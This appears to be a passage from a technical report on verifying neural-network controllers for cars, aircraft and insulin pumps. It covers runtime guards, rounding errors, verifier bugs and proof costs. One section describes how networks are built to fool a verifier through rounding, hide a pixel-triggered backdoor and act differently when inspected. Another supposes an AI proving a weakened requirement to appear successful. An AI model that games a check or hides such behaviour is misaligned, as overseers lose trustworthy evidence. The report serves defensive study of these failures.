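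When a network has few enough possible inputs, engineers can find all its errors in advance. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, trained networks to reproduce the tables of two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one for turning and one for climbing or descending. They then ran every input in the tables through the networks and stored each input that produced a wrong answer, together with the right answer. In use, the system checks this list first and runs the network only if the input is not there. The networks were right on 99.65 per cent of inputs for turning and 97.77 per cent for climbing or descending.

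The combined systems take up about 5 and 223 megabytes, compared with 4 gigabytes for a full table. The list of errors accounts for over 99 per cent of the larger figure, although more compact storage could cut the total to about 20 megabytes. A worse network would be just as safe but need a longer list. The system is guaranteed to agree with the table at every grid point, but this does not show that the table's advice prevents collisions. A version for the full operating range would have to cover far more states, over a billion for each part of the turning system, and Christensen and colleagues warn that it would be considerably larger.

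### How often guards intervene

A guard that rejected every command from the network would make the system safe but the network useless. The safety proof is the same however many commands the guard rejects, so only measurements can show how much of the network's benefit remains.

| System | Setting | Guard overruled or replaced the network's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rover among obstacles | Simulation | in 456 of 10,000 runs |
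| Insulin pump | Simulation with a poorly trained network | in 250 of the first 400 runs and none of the next 9,600 |
| Twelve robots crossing a circle | Simulation | 10 times in one run |
| BMW in city traffic | Recorded human driving | in 101 of 6,157 checks |
| Collision avoidance by turning | Every input in the table | on 0.35% of inputs |
| Collision avoidance by climbing | Every input in the table | on 2.23% of inputs |

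These rates are in different units, so they can't be used to rank the designs. A rate also depends on the network as much as on the guard. Phan and colleagues stopped training the insulin network early so that it would make mistakes. Whenever the guard took over, the network kept proposing doses, which the pump did not deliver, and learned from penalties for the dangerous ones. After the first 400 runs, the guard never had to act again. In a separate test without the guard, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs and the retrained one in none. The retrained network also scored almost three times as high for keeping blood sugar near the target.

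The rover improved in the same way. Without the guard, its network reached the target in 865 of 1,000 runs before retraining and in 970 afterwards. In these simulations, the guard's interventions improved performance as well as safety. Retraining a network inside a patient's pump would be riskier, since the guard protects only against the dangers that its requirement covers.

The BMW figures are the most useful for judging over-caution, because Pek and Althoff looked at every rejection individually. They recorded four drives between a suburb and Munich, averaging 23 minutes each, and afterwards checked whether the guard would have accepted what the human driver did. They report the drive with the most interventions. The guard would have stepped in on 1.64 per cent of checks. Of these 101 cases, 47 were justified:

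- in 26, the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead;
- in 18, the car's picture of its surroundings was too uncertain;
- in 3, a pedestrian had suddenly stepped into the road.

The other 54 were false alarms. In 33 of them, the guard had no right-of-way information, so it accounted for the possibility that an oncoming car would turn across the BMW's path. In 14, the software failed to find an escape plan that existed. The remaining 7 came from a single car that turned into a car park missing from the map.

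If the checks were evenly spaced, the false alarms took up about 12 seconds of the drive. The longest lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30 per cent. Pek and Althoff think passengers would not immediately notice this, though a driver behind might notice sooner. Engineers can fix the causes of most of the false alarms, for example by adding right-of-way rules. But each new rule adds an assumption about what other people will do, and the guard gives less protection whenever someone breaks that rule.

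### When there is no safe state to reach

Every design in this section assumes that the machine can reach a safe state and stay there. For a rover, standing still is enough. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so Singletary and colleagues used a level 180-degree turn as their fallback, and Mehmood and colleagues started with a plan in which every aircraft circles indefinitely. Circling gives people time to find a better solution, but it is safe only until the fuel runs low, so somebody has to be available to find one before then.

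A turn also needs room. An aircraft flying at speed V and banked at an angle φ turns with a radius of

V² / (g tan φ)

where g is the acceleration of gravity. At 200 metres per second (an invented speed) and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres and the pilot feels 2 g. Banking at 75 degrees shortens it to 1.1 kilometres but raises the load to 3.9 g, almost the limit in the F-16 tests. An aircraft heading straight for a boundary 1 kilometre away therefore has no escape within both limits, and the guard has to act earlier.

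For the insulin pump, the most cautious action is to switch it off, because the controller cannot remove insulin the patient has already received. This protects against low blood sugar, the more immediate danger. But a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin becomes seriously ill within hours or days, so switching the pump off is safe only for a limited time. Phan and colleagues' guard prevents blood sugar from falling below 4 millimoles per litre but does not enforce the upper limit of 11, so the network has to keep the patient below that.

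The safest place for a car to stop can depend on facts its software has missed. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after certain collisions, and dragged her about 6 metres (20 feet). California suspended Cruise's permits later that month.

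Pulling over is normally a good fallback, but it was the wrong one here because a person was under the car. A proof that the car would reach the kerb without hitting anything ahead of it would not have helped. The crash also began with another driver's mistake, the kind of event that legal safety leaves out. Engineers could add a rule that the car must not move after hitting a person, but the car would have to detect that it had hit one, which again depends on its sensors and the software that interprets them.

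A state that is safe for one car can also be unsafe for a city when many cars enter it at once. When a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained that its cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is clear to proceed. So many cars sent requests at once that the replies were slow.

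The safe state has to remain safe when the whole fleet enters it together. Dozens of stationary cars can hold up fire engines during an emergency, even if one would only be a nuisance. The fallback depended on a shared resource, and the same event triggered it in many cars at once. An analysis of a single car would miss this common cause, just as a careless fault tree misses a shared radar.

### Whether safety should rest on AI at all

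Winther and Fredriksen, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, argue that engineers should first look for a design in which safety does not depend on the AI. An AI that must itself be provably safe is limited to techniques its designers can analyse, and so loses much of the ability that made it attractive. If conventional equipment guarantees safety instead, the AI can be as complicated as its designers like and can even keep learning. Nuclear power stations already separate the system that runs the reactor from the one that shuts it down. With this arrangement, an AI that performs badly triggers the safety equipment too often, which makes the system less reliable but not less safe.

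In *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*, Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén take a similar position on aircraft electronics. They want engineers to start from the hazards and decide on safety monitors at the level of the whole system before choosing a network.

The main objection is that a conventional guard may block correct actions by the network. Winther and Fredriksen concede this for guards that inspect the AI's output, which discard any command they do not recognise as acceptable, even one better than a conventional controller could produce. They prefer to monitor the machine's state and intervene at the last possible moment. For a car with good sensors on a dry road, that moment comes late enough for the network to handle nearly all the driving. The guard restricts the network most where it has to allow for the worst case in braking, other people's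 behaviour or its own measurements.

The guard also has to detect the danger, which is a harder problem. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a car could avoid collisions using radar or laser distance sensors with simple rules, and keep its lane by following a cable buried in the road. Distance sensors work for following another car, where the guard needs only the gap and the speeds, but the lane-keeping method would require cables in every road the car uses. Simple rules are also inadequate for a pedestrian at the kerb, because the right response depends on whether the object is a person and might step out. A guard that treated every object near the road as a possible pedestrian would make the car drive very slowly, and one that told them apart would need its own neural network. Winther and Fredriksen accept that AI may be the only realistic option for some functions in autonomous driving,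 and that it may perform safety functions there.

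## Whether the proof holds for the system that is deployed

A proof about a network or its guard applies to a mathematical model, and the fourth premise of the safety argument is that the deployed system and its surroundings fit that model. Friction or rain can cause a mismatch, and so can the way a computer adds numbers. The program that produced the proof may also contain bugs, which would put the third premise in doubt too.

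### Rounding and the order of addition

Most verification tools treat a network's weights and sums as real numbers with unlimited digits. Computers round after every step, and the 32-bit numbers in most networks hold only about seven significant digits.

Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A network that brakes whenever the sum exceeds 1,005 would brake only in the second case. The exact sum is 1,008, so a proof based on exact arithmetic would show that the network brakes, even though it would not brake on a computer that added the numbers in the first order.

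Chips and software libraries add the terms of long sums in different orders to save time. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the resulting discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that verification tools produce.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for such failures in two small image classifiers. They used MIPVerify, a complete tool based on integer programming, and ran each network with five standard software routines.

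1. They took an image that the tool had proved robust and dimmed it until the proof only just succeeded. Dimming it by another ten-millionth would have made the proof fail.
2. They used the tool to find a permitted variation of this image that came very close to getting a wrong answer.
3. They repeatedly made tiny random changes to its pixels, staying within the permitted range, until rounding tipped the network into a wrong answer.

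Tests of 32 images from each of two collections with all five routines found a wrong answer in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest routine, which also has the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of these.

Each of the 82 images contradicts a proof, but a camera would hardly ever produce an image so close to the threshold by chance. Over-approximation also gives some protection. Jia and Rinard tried CROWN, a tool that calculates linear bounds, on the 32 images of handwritten digits. It proved 29 of the originals robust but none of the dimmed versions, because its bounds were too loose for images so close to the threshold.

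Jia and Rinard warn that leaving a small margin for rounding errors guarantees nothing, because somebody can design a network whose rounding errors are much larger than the margin. An example of such a margin is proving robustness to changes of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999.

### Networks designed to mislead the tool

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) presents a network designed to fool a verifier by exploiting rounding errors. A computer using 64-bit numbers calculates 10^20 + 2,020 − 10^20 as zero if it works from left to right. One neuron in the network adds a huge number, its negative and 1. The running network adds the 1 last and gets 1, but the solver inside the verifier MIPVerify lost the 1 to rounding and got 0. MIPVerify therefore reported that no input could change the network's answer, when many could. Zombori and colleagues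 tried 8,500 combinations of settings with three different solvers, and MIPVerify was wrong every time.

They then used this neuron to hide a backdoor in a network that reads handwritten digits. If the top left pixel is brighter than 5 per cent of the maximum, the backdoor can trigger any behaviour the attacker chooses. That pixel is black in every image of the standard collection, so ordinary tests would miss the backdoor too. The huge weights look suspicious, but an attacker can spread them over 20 or 50 layers. Very small changes to the weights defeat this attack, though Zombori and colleagues expect that other attacks are possible.

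The same trick could make a network behave differently on two computers. If the inspector's machine and the customer's machine add the numbers in different orders, the neuron could give 0 during the inspection and 1 in service. A verification tool with perfect arithmetic would not prevent this, because its proof could be correct for the network computed in real numbers. The inspector would have to analyse the network as the customer's machine runs it, including the order of the additions in every sum. This matters most to a carmaker that buys a network from a supplier it does not fully trust.

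### Proofs that allow for rounding

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined how much danger remains when nobody has tampered with the network. The study concerns a quick test for robustness:

m > L × ε

Here m is the lead of the network's chosen answer over the second-highest-scoring one, L limits how fast this lead can shrink as the input changes, and ε is the size of the permitted change. Murray used a version of the test that calculates with exact fractions and whose software had been proved correct.

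Murray found false guarantees for three ordinary image networks, but only for permitted changes of about two millionths or less. At the usual sizes, between 0.14 and 0.3, a search through ordinary images found none. Murray then added a million to every neuron in one layer of the digit-reading network and cancelled this out in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but the rounding errors grew about a millionfold. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the test still classed 9,549 of 10,000 images as robust. The search showed that 24 of these guarantees were false. After similar tampering with the network for small colour photographs, almost 8 per cent of the guarantees were false.

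Murray's remedy is in essence to add an allowance r for the worst possible rounding error:

m > L × ε + r

In an invented example where m is 0.50 and L × ε is 0.45, an allowance of 0.00001 makes no difference, but an allowance of 0.1 for a tampered network correctly blocks the guarantee. The new test takes milliseconds per image and loses few guarantees, except on the colour photographs, where extra measurements before deployment recover most of those lost. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but the software that issues the guarantees is a separate Python program without such a proof.

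Another remedy is to restrict the network to coarsely spaced values. If every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the total rounding error is always below 0.005, rounding to the nearest 0.01 restores the exact result on any machine. Jia and Rinard point out that there is much less research on training and verifying such networks than on training and verifying ordinary ones.

For a small control network, accidental rounding is a minor concern. If it changed the car's acceleration by a millionth of a metre per second squared for five seconds, the car would end up about a hundredth of a millimetre from its calculated position. A proof with any reasonable margin would still hold.

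### Bugs in verification tools

A verification tool is ordinary software, often written by a small research group, and a bug can make it report a proof that doesn't exist. A reported violation is easy to check, but a false report of a proof is hard to notice because it looks the same as a true one. In competitions, such an error is discovered only if another tool finds a violation. The designers of the transformer problems in the annual competition left out most images for which they could find a violation, and Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that this set may therefore fail to reveal unsound tools.

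*SoundnessBench* (2024) provides verification problems with known violations. Its designers train each network to give wrong answers on inputs chosen in advance and correct, robust answers almost everywhere else. Standard search methods therefore rarely find the planted errors, so a tool has to do the verification itself. Every planted input violates the requirement, so any answer of "proved" is false. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 planted violations, and it exposed bugs in three well-known tools, α,β-CROWN (the repeated winner of the competition), Marabou and NeuralSAT. It can reveal only bugs that its networks trigger, so a tool that passes may still have others.

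The competition also counts wrong answers, together with violations reported without a valid example. Kaulen and colleagues give two counts for the main track in 2025, and Ladner and colleagues give one for 2026. A dash means the tool did not take part.

| Tool | 2025, exact checking | 2025, tolerance of one millionth | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
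| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |

In 2025 the organisers made two counts of the tools that gave wrong or unsupported answers, because some violations occurred on one machine but not on another. Suppose a network's output must not exceed 1.5. A tool might find an input for which its own graphics processor calculates 1.50000002, while the organisers' machine adds the numbers in a different order and gets 1.49999998. In the first count, the organisers accepted a violation only if it also occurred on their machine, and three tools gave wrong or unsupported answers. In the second count, they also accepted violations that came within a millionth of breaking the requirement, and the number of such tools rose to five.

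The total number of errors rose from 62 to 495. For every tool, the increase equals the fall in accepted proofs, so all 433 additional errors were answers of "proved" that a newly accepted violation contradicted. These errors are not necessarily bugs. If a network's highest possible output is 1.4999995, a tool that proves the output stays below 1.5 is right, but its answer would still count as wrong under the tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance changes the problem, so two contradictory answers can both be correct.

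The 2026 rules deal with this by allowing a small tolerance on the output but none on the input, which must lie exactly within the permitted range. If the output falls short of breaking the requirement by no more than a ten-thousandth, the tool that found the input still gets full points, but the organisers do not use that input to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Even so, eight of the 13 tools gave wrong or unsupported answers.

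Some of the largest numbers come from tools whose developers acknowledge their limits. SobolBox tests sample inputs and reports "proved" if it finds no violation, which its developer describes as unsound. Agate's developer calls it an early version. But NeuralSAT finished fourth in 2026, and about one in 29 of its definite answers was wrong or unsupported. An engineer could not use such a tool alone to justify a safety claim. α,β-CROWN had only one such answer against 3,164 correct ones, and five tools had none, including the AI-coded vibecheck. Having none is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out false proofs on problems where every tool missed the violation.

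Running a second tool helps only if it does not share the first one's mistakes. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs showed that separately written software often fails on the same hard cases. This probably applies here too, because the best tools all use similar linear bounds and branch-and-bound. ACT includes a check that needs less computation. It runs the network on sample inputs and confirms that the results lie within the calculated bounds, since any result outside them reveals a bug.

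### Proofs that another program can check

A better remedy is to have the tool output its proof as a certificate that a separate, much simpler program can check. For the two-neuron network, the certificate could list the straight-line bound on each neuron's output. The checker confirms that each bound follows from the ReLU rule and the permitted range of inputs, then adds the bounds and compares the total with the required limit of 1.5. This check does not depend on the tool being correct or on how it found the bounds. If the tool split the problem into parts, the certificate needs such a list for every part, and the checker also confirms that the parts cover the whole input range. The checker can be short enough for people to review line by line, or even to prove correct, and it can calculate with exact fractions.

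The main difficulty is the size of the certificate. Twenty rounds of splitting can produce about a million parts. If the certificate stored one 8-byte number per neuron for each part, a network of 300 neurons would need a certificate of about 2.5 gigabytes, although the network itself takes up far less than a megabyte. Checking the certificate would also add to the computing time, although the checker does not have to repeat the search that produced the proof.

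The competition does not yet require certificates. Kaulen and colleagues called them a longer-term goal in 2025, and Ladner and colleagues repeated this in 2026. Certificates would catch bugs and rounding errors in the tool, but not rounding errors in the deployed network, because they describe the real-number version of the network.

### Allowing for errors in the physical model

Tran and colleagues' proof for the car-following network failed when they added a little friction, although neither their tool nor the computer's arithmetic was at fault. Engineers can guard against such surprises by building a limited error into the model:

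x′ = f(x, u) + w, with |w| ≤ W

Here f(x, u) is the model's prediction of the next state from the current state x and the command u, and w is the difference between this prediction and the actual next state. The analysis must cover every error up to the limit W at every step. If Tran and colleagues had analysed the frictionless car with a limit large enough to cover the effect of friction, a sound tool could not have returned a proof, because the error term would have allowed the same violations.

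This protection uses up some of the safety margin. If the car's acceleration can differ from the prediction by 0.3 metres per second squared in either direction, a proof covering five seconds needs almost 6 metres of extra room, or almost 20 metres if the difference can reach 1 metre per second squared.

The proof now depends on W, which engineers have to measure. If 1,000 independent test drives stay within the limit, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of similar drives would exceed it. This evidence also comes from testing, but it is easier to collect than evidence about crashes, because engineers can measure how far the car departs from the model on every drive, whereas almost no drives end in a crash. If the largest error in 1,000 drives is a third of the limit, they also have some reason to expect that larger errors are rare. These conclusions do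 not apply to untested tyres or road surfaces.

Engineers can treat sensor noise like the camera errors in a perception contract, for example by assuming that the radar is accurate to within half a metre. This assumption covers ordinary noise, but not a frozen radar or one that is tracking the wrong vehicle, since the error could then be tens of metres. An error limit wide enough to include such faults would make almost any proof impossible, so engineers have to handle them separately, for example with a second sensor.

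The weights can vary too. Newcomb and Ochoa describe a method, published by Meyer in 2023, that calculates bounds on a network's output when both its inputs and its weights lie within known ranges. Suppose each neuron's output in the two-neuron network is multiplied by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1. Only one neuron is active at a time, so the network's output cannot exceed 1.1, and every network in this range meets the required limit of 1.5. The proof remains valid after retraining if the weights stay within the range. But ranges wide enough to include every change would often make the bounds too loose to prove anything, and the engineers would then have to repeat the analysis.

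A network can also change without retraining. Developers often convert the weights to 8-bit numbers so the network runs faster on a car's small processor. A proof about the original weights does not cover the converted ones unless the analysis allowed for the difference. A simple precaution is to analyse the final file, record its digital fingerprint, and have the car check that its copy matches before using the network.

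### Checking the assumptions while the system runs

Engineers can also check at runtime whether the assumptions behind a proof still hold. One kind of monitor compares the model's predictions with what the machine does. If the model predicts that a car will slow at 5 metres per second squared, give or take 0.3, and the sensors measure only 3, the proof no longer applies and the fallback controller should take over.

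However, the fallback controller's proof may assume the same brakes and the same road. If the monitor detects a slippery road only when the fallback controller brakes hard, the car may already be too close to stop. Monitoring helps in this case only if an earlier sign, such as wheelspin or rain on the windscreen, reveals the problem. The fallback controller also needs a proof based on more pessimistic assumptions than the network's.

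Another kind of monitor checks whether the system is still in its operating domain. Some limits are easy to check. For example, a car can compare its speed with a maximum, its position with a map and the outside temperature with a threshold for ice. The limits also have to leave the system enough time to respond. If a car is safe only in light rain and needs a minute to leave the motorway, it has to start leaving at least a minute before the rain becomes heavy.

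Other limits are much harder to check than a speed limit because the monitor has to interpret a scene. To confirm that there are no roadworks ahead, for example, it has to recognise cones, signs, lorries and workers in countless arrangements. Software that does this usually includes a neural network, and there is no precise requirement that the network could be proved to meet. The monitor may therefore fail in exactly the unusual situations it is supposed to detect.

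Waymo's driverless cars ran into this kind of situation in 2026. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic.

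On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the company had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

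A proof would have been exposed to the same problem, although no proof failed in this case. The same stretch of road on a map can be an ordinary freeway in the morning and a building site at night. A proof that the car keeps its distance from other vehicles on an open freeway would not establish whether it should be in a closed lane at all. If the analysis assumed that the lane was open, the car would need to recognise the closure to detect that the assumption no longer held.

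Similar incidents on 18 May had led to an earlier restriction and corrective steps, but the DMV found that the pattern continued. Closures are uncommon on any one trip and vary, so tests of a new fix may not include the arrangement of cones and vehicles that makes it fail. Keeping the cars off freeways altogether is cruder, but enforcing it requires only a map. The DMV will lift its restriction only when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

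## The effort and expertise that formal analysis takes

A verification tool can check the ten requirements on the ACAS Xu networks overnight, unattended, but people had to write those requirements first. They also have to model the machine, interpret inconclusive results and start again when the design changes. Researchers seldom record how long this work takes, and the best records come from a program that contains no AI.

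### What it cost to prove an operating-system kernel correct

seL4 is a kernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what memory each program can use and when it can run. It has about 8,500 lines of code in the programming language C. A team in Sydney proved that this code behaves as a separate mathematical description says it should, and finished in July 2009. They wrote the proof in Isabelle, a program that checks every step. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give the effort in person-years.

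| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and programming the kernel | 2.2 |
| Building general proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Writing an abstract description and a detailed one | 0.5 |
| Proving that the detailed description matches the abstract one | 8 |
| Proving that the C code matches the detailed description | 3 |

The proof took about nine times as much work as developing the kernel. Together they took 22.7 person-years and cost about $3 million, or $362 per line of code. In the eight-year stage, 80 per cent of the effort went into invariants, which are facts that must stay true whatever the kernel does. For example, every task in the queue to run must be able to run. Each invariant needs a proof for every operation that might break it.

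Estimates of the extra cost vary because they count different things. Ordinary development of such a kernel would take about 4 person-years, according to a standard formula. Klein, Andronick and colleagues say in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that the verified kernel cost about five times as much as good conventional engineering. The 2014 paper estimates that a second verified kernel would take 8 person-years, twice the conventional figure, because the general tools now exist.

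The proof this money paid for also exposed defects in the C code. Early use, including students' projects, had uncovered 16, and the proof found another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the design, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

People often summarise the seL4 project as 20 lines of proof per line of code. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on the microkerneldude blog by a member of the seL4 team, objects to this summary. The team wrote 165,000 lines of proof by hand, or 19 per line of C, but the ratio is a poor measure of efficiency because it doesn't account for how much the proof establishes. For example, a proof about a sorting program might show only that the output is in order and has the right length. A program that answered "0, 1, 2" to every list of three numbers would meet that requirement. A better requirement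 adds that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Proving this takes more lines for a program of the same length, which raises the ratio.

In the seL4 proofs, the length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the length of the statement being proved, so a statement twice as long needed about four times as much proof. Dividing a system into independent parts should therefore save work, but the parts of seL4 depend on each other too closely to be divided this way. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report that the same pattern held in only about 50 of some 200 entries in a public archive of proofs, and most of those 50 were about software. They know of no reliable general way to predict how much effort a proof will take.

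### Why these figures do not fit a neural network

The code of the car-following network is a short loop of multiplications and additions. Proving the loop correct would take little work compared with the seL4 proof, but it would show only that the computer multiplies and adds correctly. Whether the car brakes depends on the network's 1,821 stored numbers. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) explains that engineers cannot trace a network's weights, neurons or lines of code to particular requirements, because none of them represents a design choice.

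The seL4 team knew why each part of the kernel was there and could turn that knowledge into invariants. Nobody understands a neural network's weights in this way, so a tool has to work through the cases by computation, which replaces most of the labour that the seL4 proof required. However, nobody can write down everything a network that recognises pedestrians should do, as the seL4 team could for what a user of the kernel should see. A proof about a car also needs a model of tyres, roads and other drivers, whereas a kernel proof needs a model of a processor, which engineers designed to behave predictably.

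A budget based on lines of code would therefore be meaningless for a neural network. The seL4 records are more useful for budgeting specific tasks that both kinds of project share.

### The work around the tool

Writing the requirement takes someone who understands the hazard and someone who can express it in mathematics. The first attempt is likely to be wrong. Writing seL4's abstract description took only four person-months, but the team changed it about 300 times during the first stage of the proof, partly to correct mistakes and partly to make the proof easier. ACAS Xu's developers had to examine violations in 35 networks before concluding that the requirement was wrong.

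Tools can sometimes calculate a number that engineers would otherwise have to guess. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) used Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, to analyse networks that detect faults on board a satellite. They measured how far an input can change before a network's answer becomes unstable. An engineer who knows the satellite's sensors still has to judge whether that is far enough.

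Modelling a machine takes knowledge of physics and access to the machine itself. If a carmaker needs 1,000 test drives to measure how far the car departs from its model, and each takes 15 minutes (an invented figure), the driving takes 250 hours before the analysis can start. The seL4 proofs also rely on an incomplete model, which leaves out the processor's timing and its caches, the small fast memories that hold recently used data. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe one check on such assumptions, from an American defence research programme. A team of professional attackers received full control of one part of the software on an unmanned helicopter running seL4, but couldn't break out of it to affect the rest. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the assumptions more credible but does not prove them.

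Choosing a tool's settings takes a specialist in that tool. CROWN-Reach proved the quadrotor benchmark only after the starting states were split into 1,024 pieces, and an engineer who didn't know to try this might have given up. Klein, Andronick and colleagues likewise note that in software verification, even fully automatic provers need a lot of help from their users. Competition results don't show this work, because most entrants are experts on the tools they enter.

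When a verification tool returns "unknown", engineers have to find the cause. The network may be unsafe, the requirement too strict or the over-approximation too loose, and each problem has a different fix. Someone who knows only the tool may spend weeks refining the analysis of a network that a control engineer would recognise as faulty. Definite results also take judgement to interpret. Cofer reports that Marabou confirmed one expected behaviour of a Boeing collision-avoidance network: it always turns away from an aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But the network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Engineers have to work out why, and whether retraining would fix this without breaking the behaviour already confirmed.

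Most systems also change after the first analysis, and here the seL4 team kept unusually good records.

| Change to seL4 | Time to make it | Time to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New command that combines existing ones | 1 day | Under a quarter of a person-month |
| Interrupts and a fuller memory system | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |

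The size of a code change is a poor guide to how much work it takes to repair the proof. One feature that changed less than 5 per cent of the code broke so many invariants that the repair took about a person-year.

After retraining a network, an engineer can run the tool again if the requirement and the model still apply, which may take almost no extra labour. But the tool may return "unknown" for the new network even though it proved the requirement for the old one. The engineer then has to go back to diagnosing the cause, whereas the seL4 team could see which step of their proof had failed and repair it.

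### ForMuLA, a trial on an aircraft component

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on a real industrial network in the ForMuLA project, whose report came out in April 2023. The network estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last, a task that the annual verification competition also uses. Maintenance crews use the estimates on the ground, so an error would not immediately endanger a flight.

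EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports that the partners checked data quality largely with statistics, and used formal methods to examine whether the network is stable and robust and behaves as intended. Stability here means that a small disturbance in the sensor readings causes only a small change in the estimate. The intended behaviour included monotonicity, meaning that the estimate moves in only one direction as the signs of wear increase.

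Engineers would like these properties to hold for every possible input. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) made the problem manageable by checking the properties only around the recordings in the test data. They combined over-approximation with simulations that search for violations, which left fewer cases undecided. The approach worked on this network, but a property that holds around every test recording may still fail between recordings, and Kirov and colleagues left showing how good the approximation is to future work.

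EASA says the tools are still difficult to scale, especially to networks with many inputs. Its summary gives no hours or costs, so another company could not use it to estimate a budget. It does indicate that the Collins team needed data from bearings as they wore out, colleagues who understood the estimator, and specialists who could express "worse wear, shorter life" as linear constraints. Cofer, who worked on the analysis, thought in 2023 that such evidence was achievable for networks that take a few well-defined sensor readings, but not yet for those that process images.

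### Compared with the cost of testing

Formal analysis can cost less than the alternative. The 2014 paper on seL4 compares seL4's cost of $362 per line with an industry rule of thumb of about $1,000 per line for the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. The comparison comes from seL4's own developers, relies on a rough figure, and concerns a small program for which the alternative was already very costly. Neither price would be worth paying for ordinary software whose failure has few consequences.

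If test-driving cars cost $1 per mile, a figure invented for illustration, the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation would cost about 90 times as much as seL4. But a proof that a car keeps a safe gap would replace only a little of that driving, because the mileage is evidence about the whole car, including its cameras and its responses to people who break the rules. The carmaker would also have to pay for drives to validate the proof's model.

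In a presentation on formal methods, Collins Aerospace (2019) expected them to eliminate some tests but not all. It saw the main benefit in finding defects early, before they cause expensive rework or reach a customer. By that reasoning, a tool that finds a violation early in a project may save more money than one that delivers a proof at the end.

### How AI changes the cost

As of 2016, people had written almost all of the roughly 250,000 lines of seL4 proof by hand. Microkerneldude's *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) identified this labour as the main reason for the high cost of verification. The original team had written about 15,000 lines per person-year. AI can now write such proofs for the proof checkers Isabelle and Lean.

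Lean checks every step of a proof, whoever wrote it, so nobody has to read 17 million lines to trust the result. People do have to read the statement being proved and the definitions it uses. This is easy for a well-known theorem, because the statement is usually short and mathematicians agree on its meaning. By contrast, seL4's specification has 4,900 lines, and readers have to decide whether it describes the kernel they want.

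The seL4 figures give a rough idea of how much effort AI could save on software. If AI had done the 11 person-years of proof and the general tools had already existed, designing, programming and describing the kernel would have taken 2.7 person-years, less than the 4 estimated for an ordinary kernel with no proof. The real saving would be smaller, because computing costs money and the team found mistakes in its description of the kernel by working on the proof. People would still have to decide what each failed proof attempt means for the design.

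AI saves less effort for neural networks, since tools already search for the proofs automatically. It can help more with the work around the proofs, as the quick development of vibecheck suggests. An AI could also try hundreds of settings after a tool returns "unknown", or propose barrier certificates for a solver to check, which would reduce the need for a specialist in the tool. It could also draft a model of the car. But the 250 hours of test drives would still be necessary, because nobody can work out the friction of a real road from a proof.

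Making proofs easier to produce also makes it more tempting to prove a poor requirement. An AI told to prove a sorting program correct could succeed quickly by leaving out the condition that the output contain the same numbers as the input, and Lean or Isabelle would accept the proof. Most programmers would notice that omission, but a requirement for a car might fail to account for the vehicle behind it, and noticing that takes knowledge of how crashes happen.

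## What standards and regulators accept as evidence

Even with a proof, a safety case and years of test data, engineers need an authority to accept this evidence before the public can use the system. Under most safety rules, engineers assign each function a level based on how much harm its failure could cause. The level determines how much evidence they must produce, and a regulator or an independent assessor checks it.

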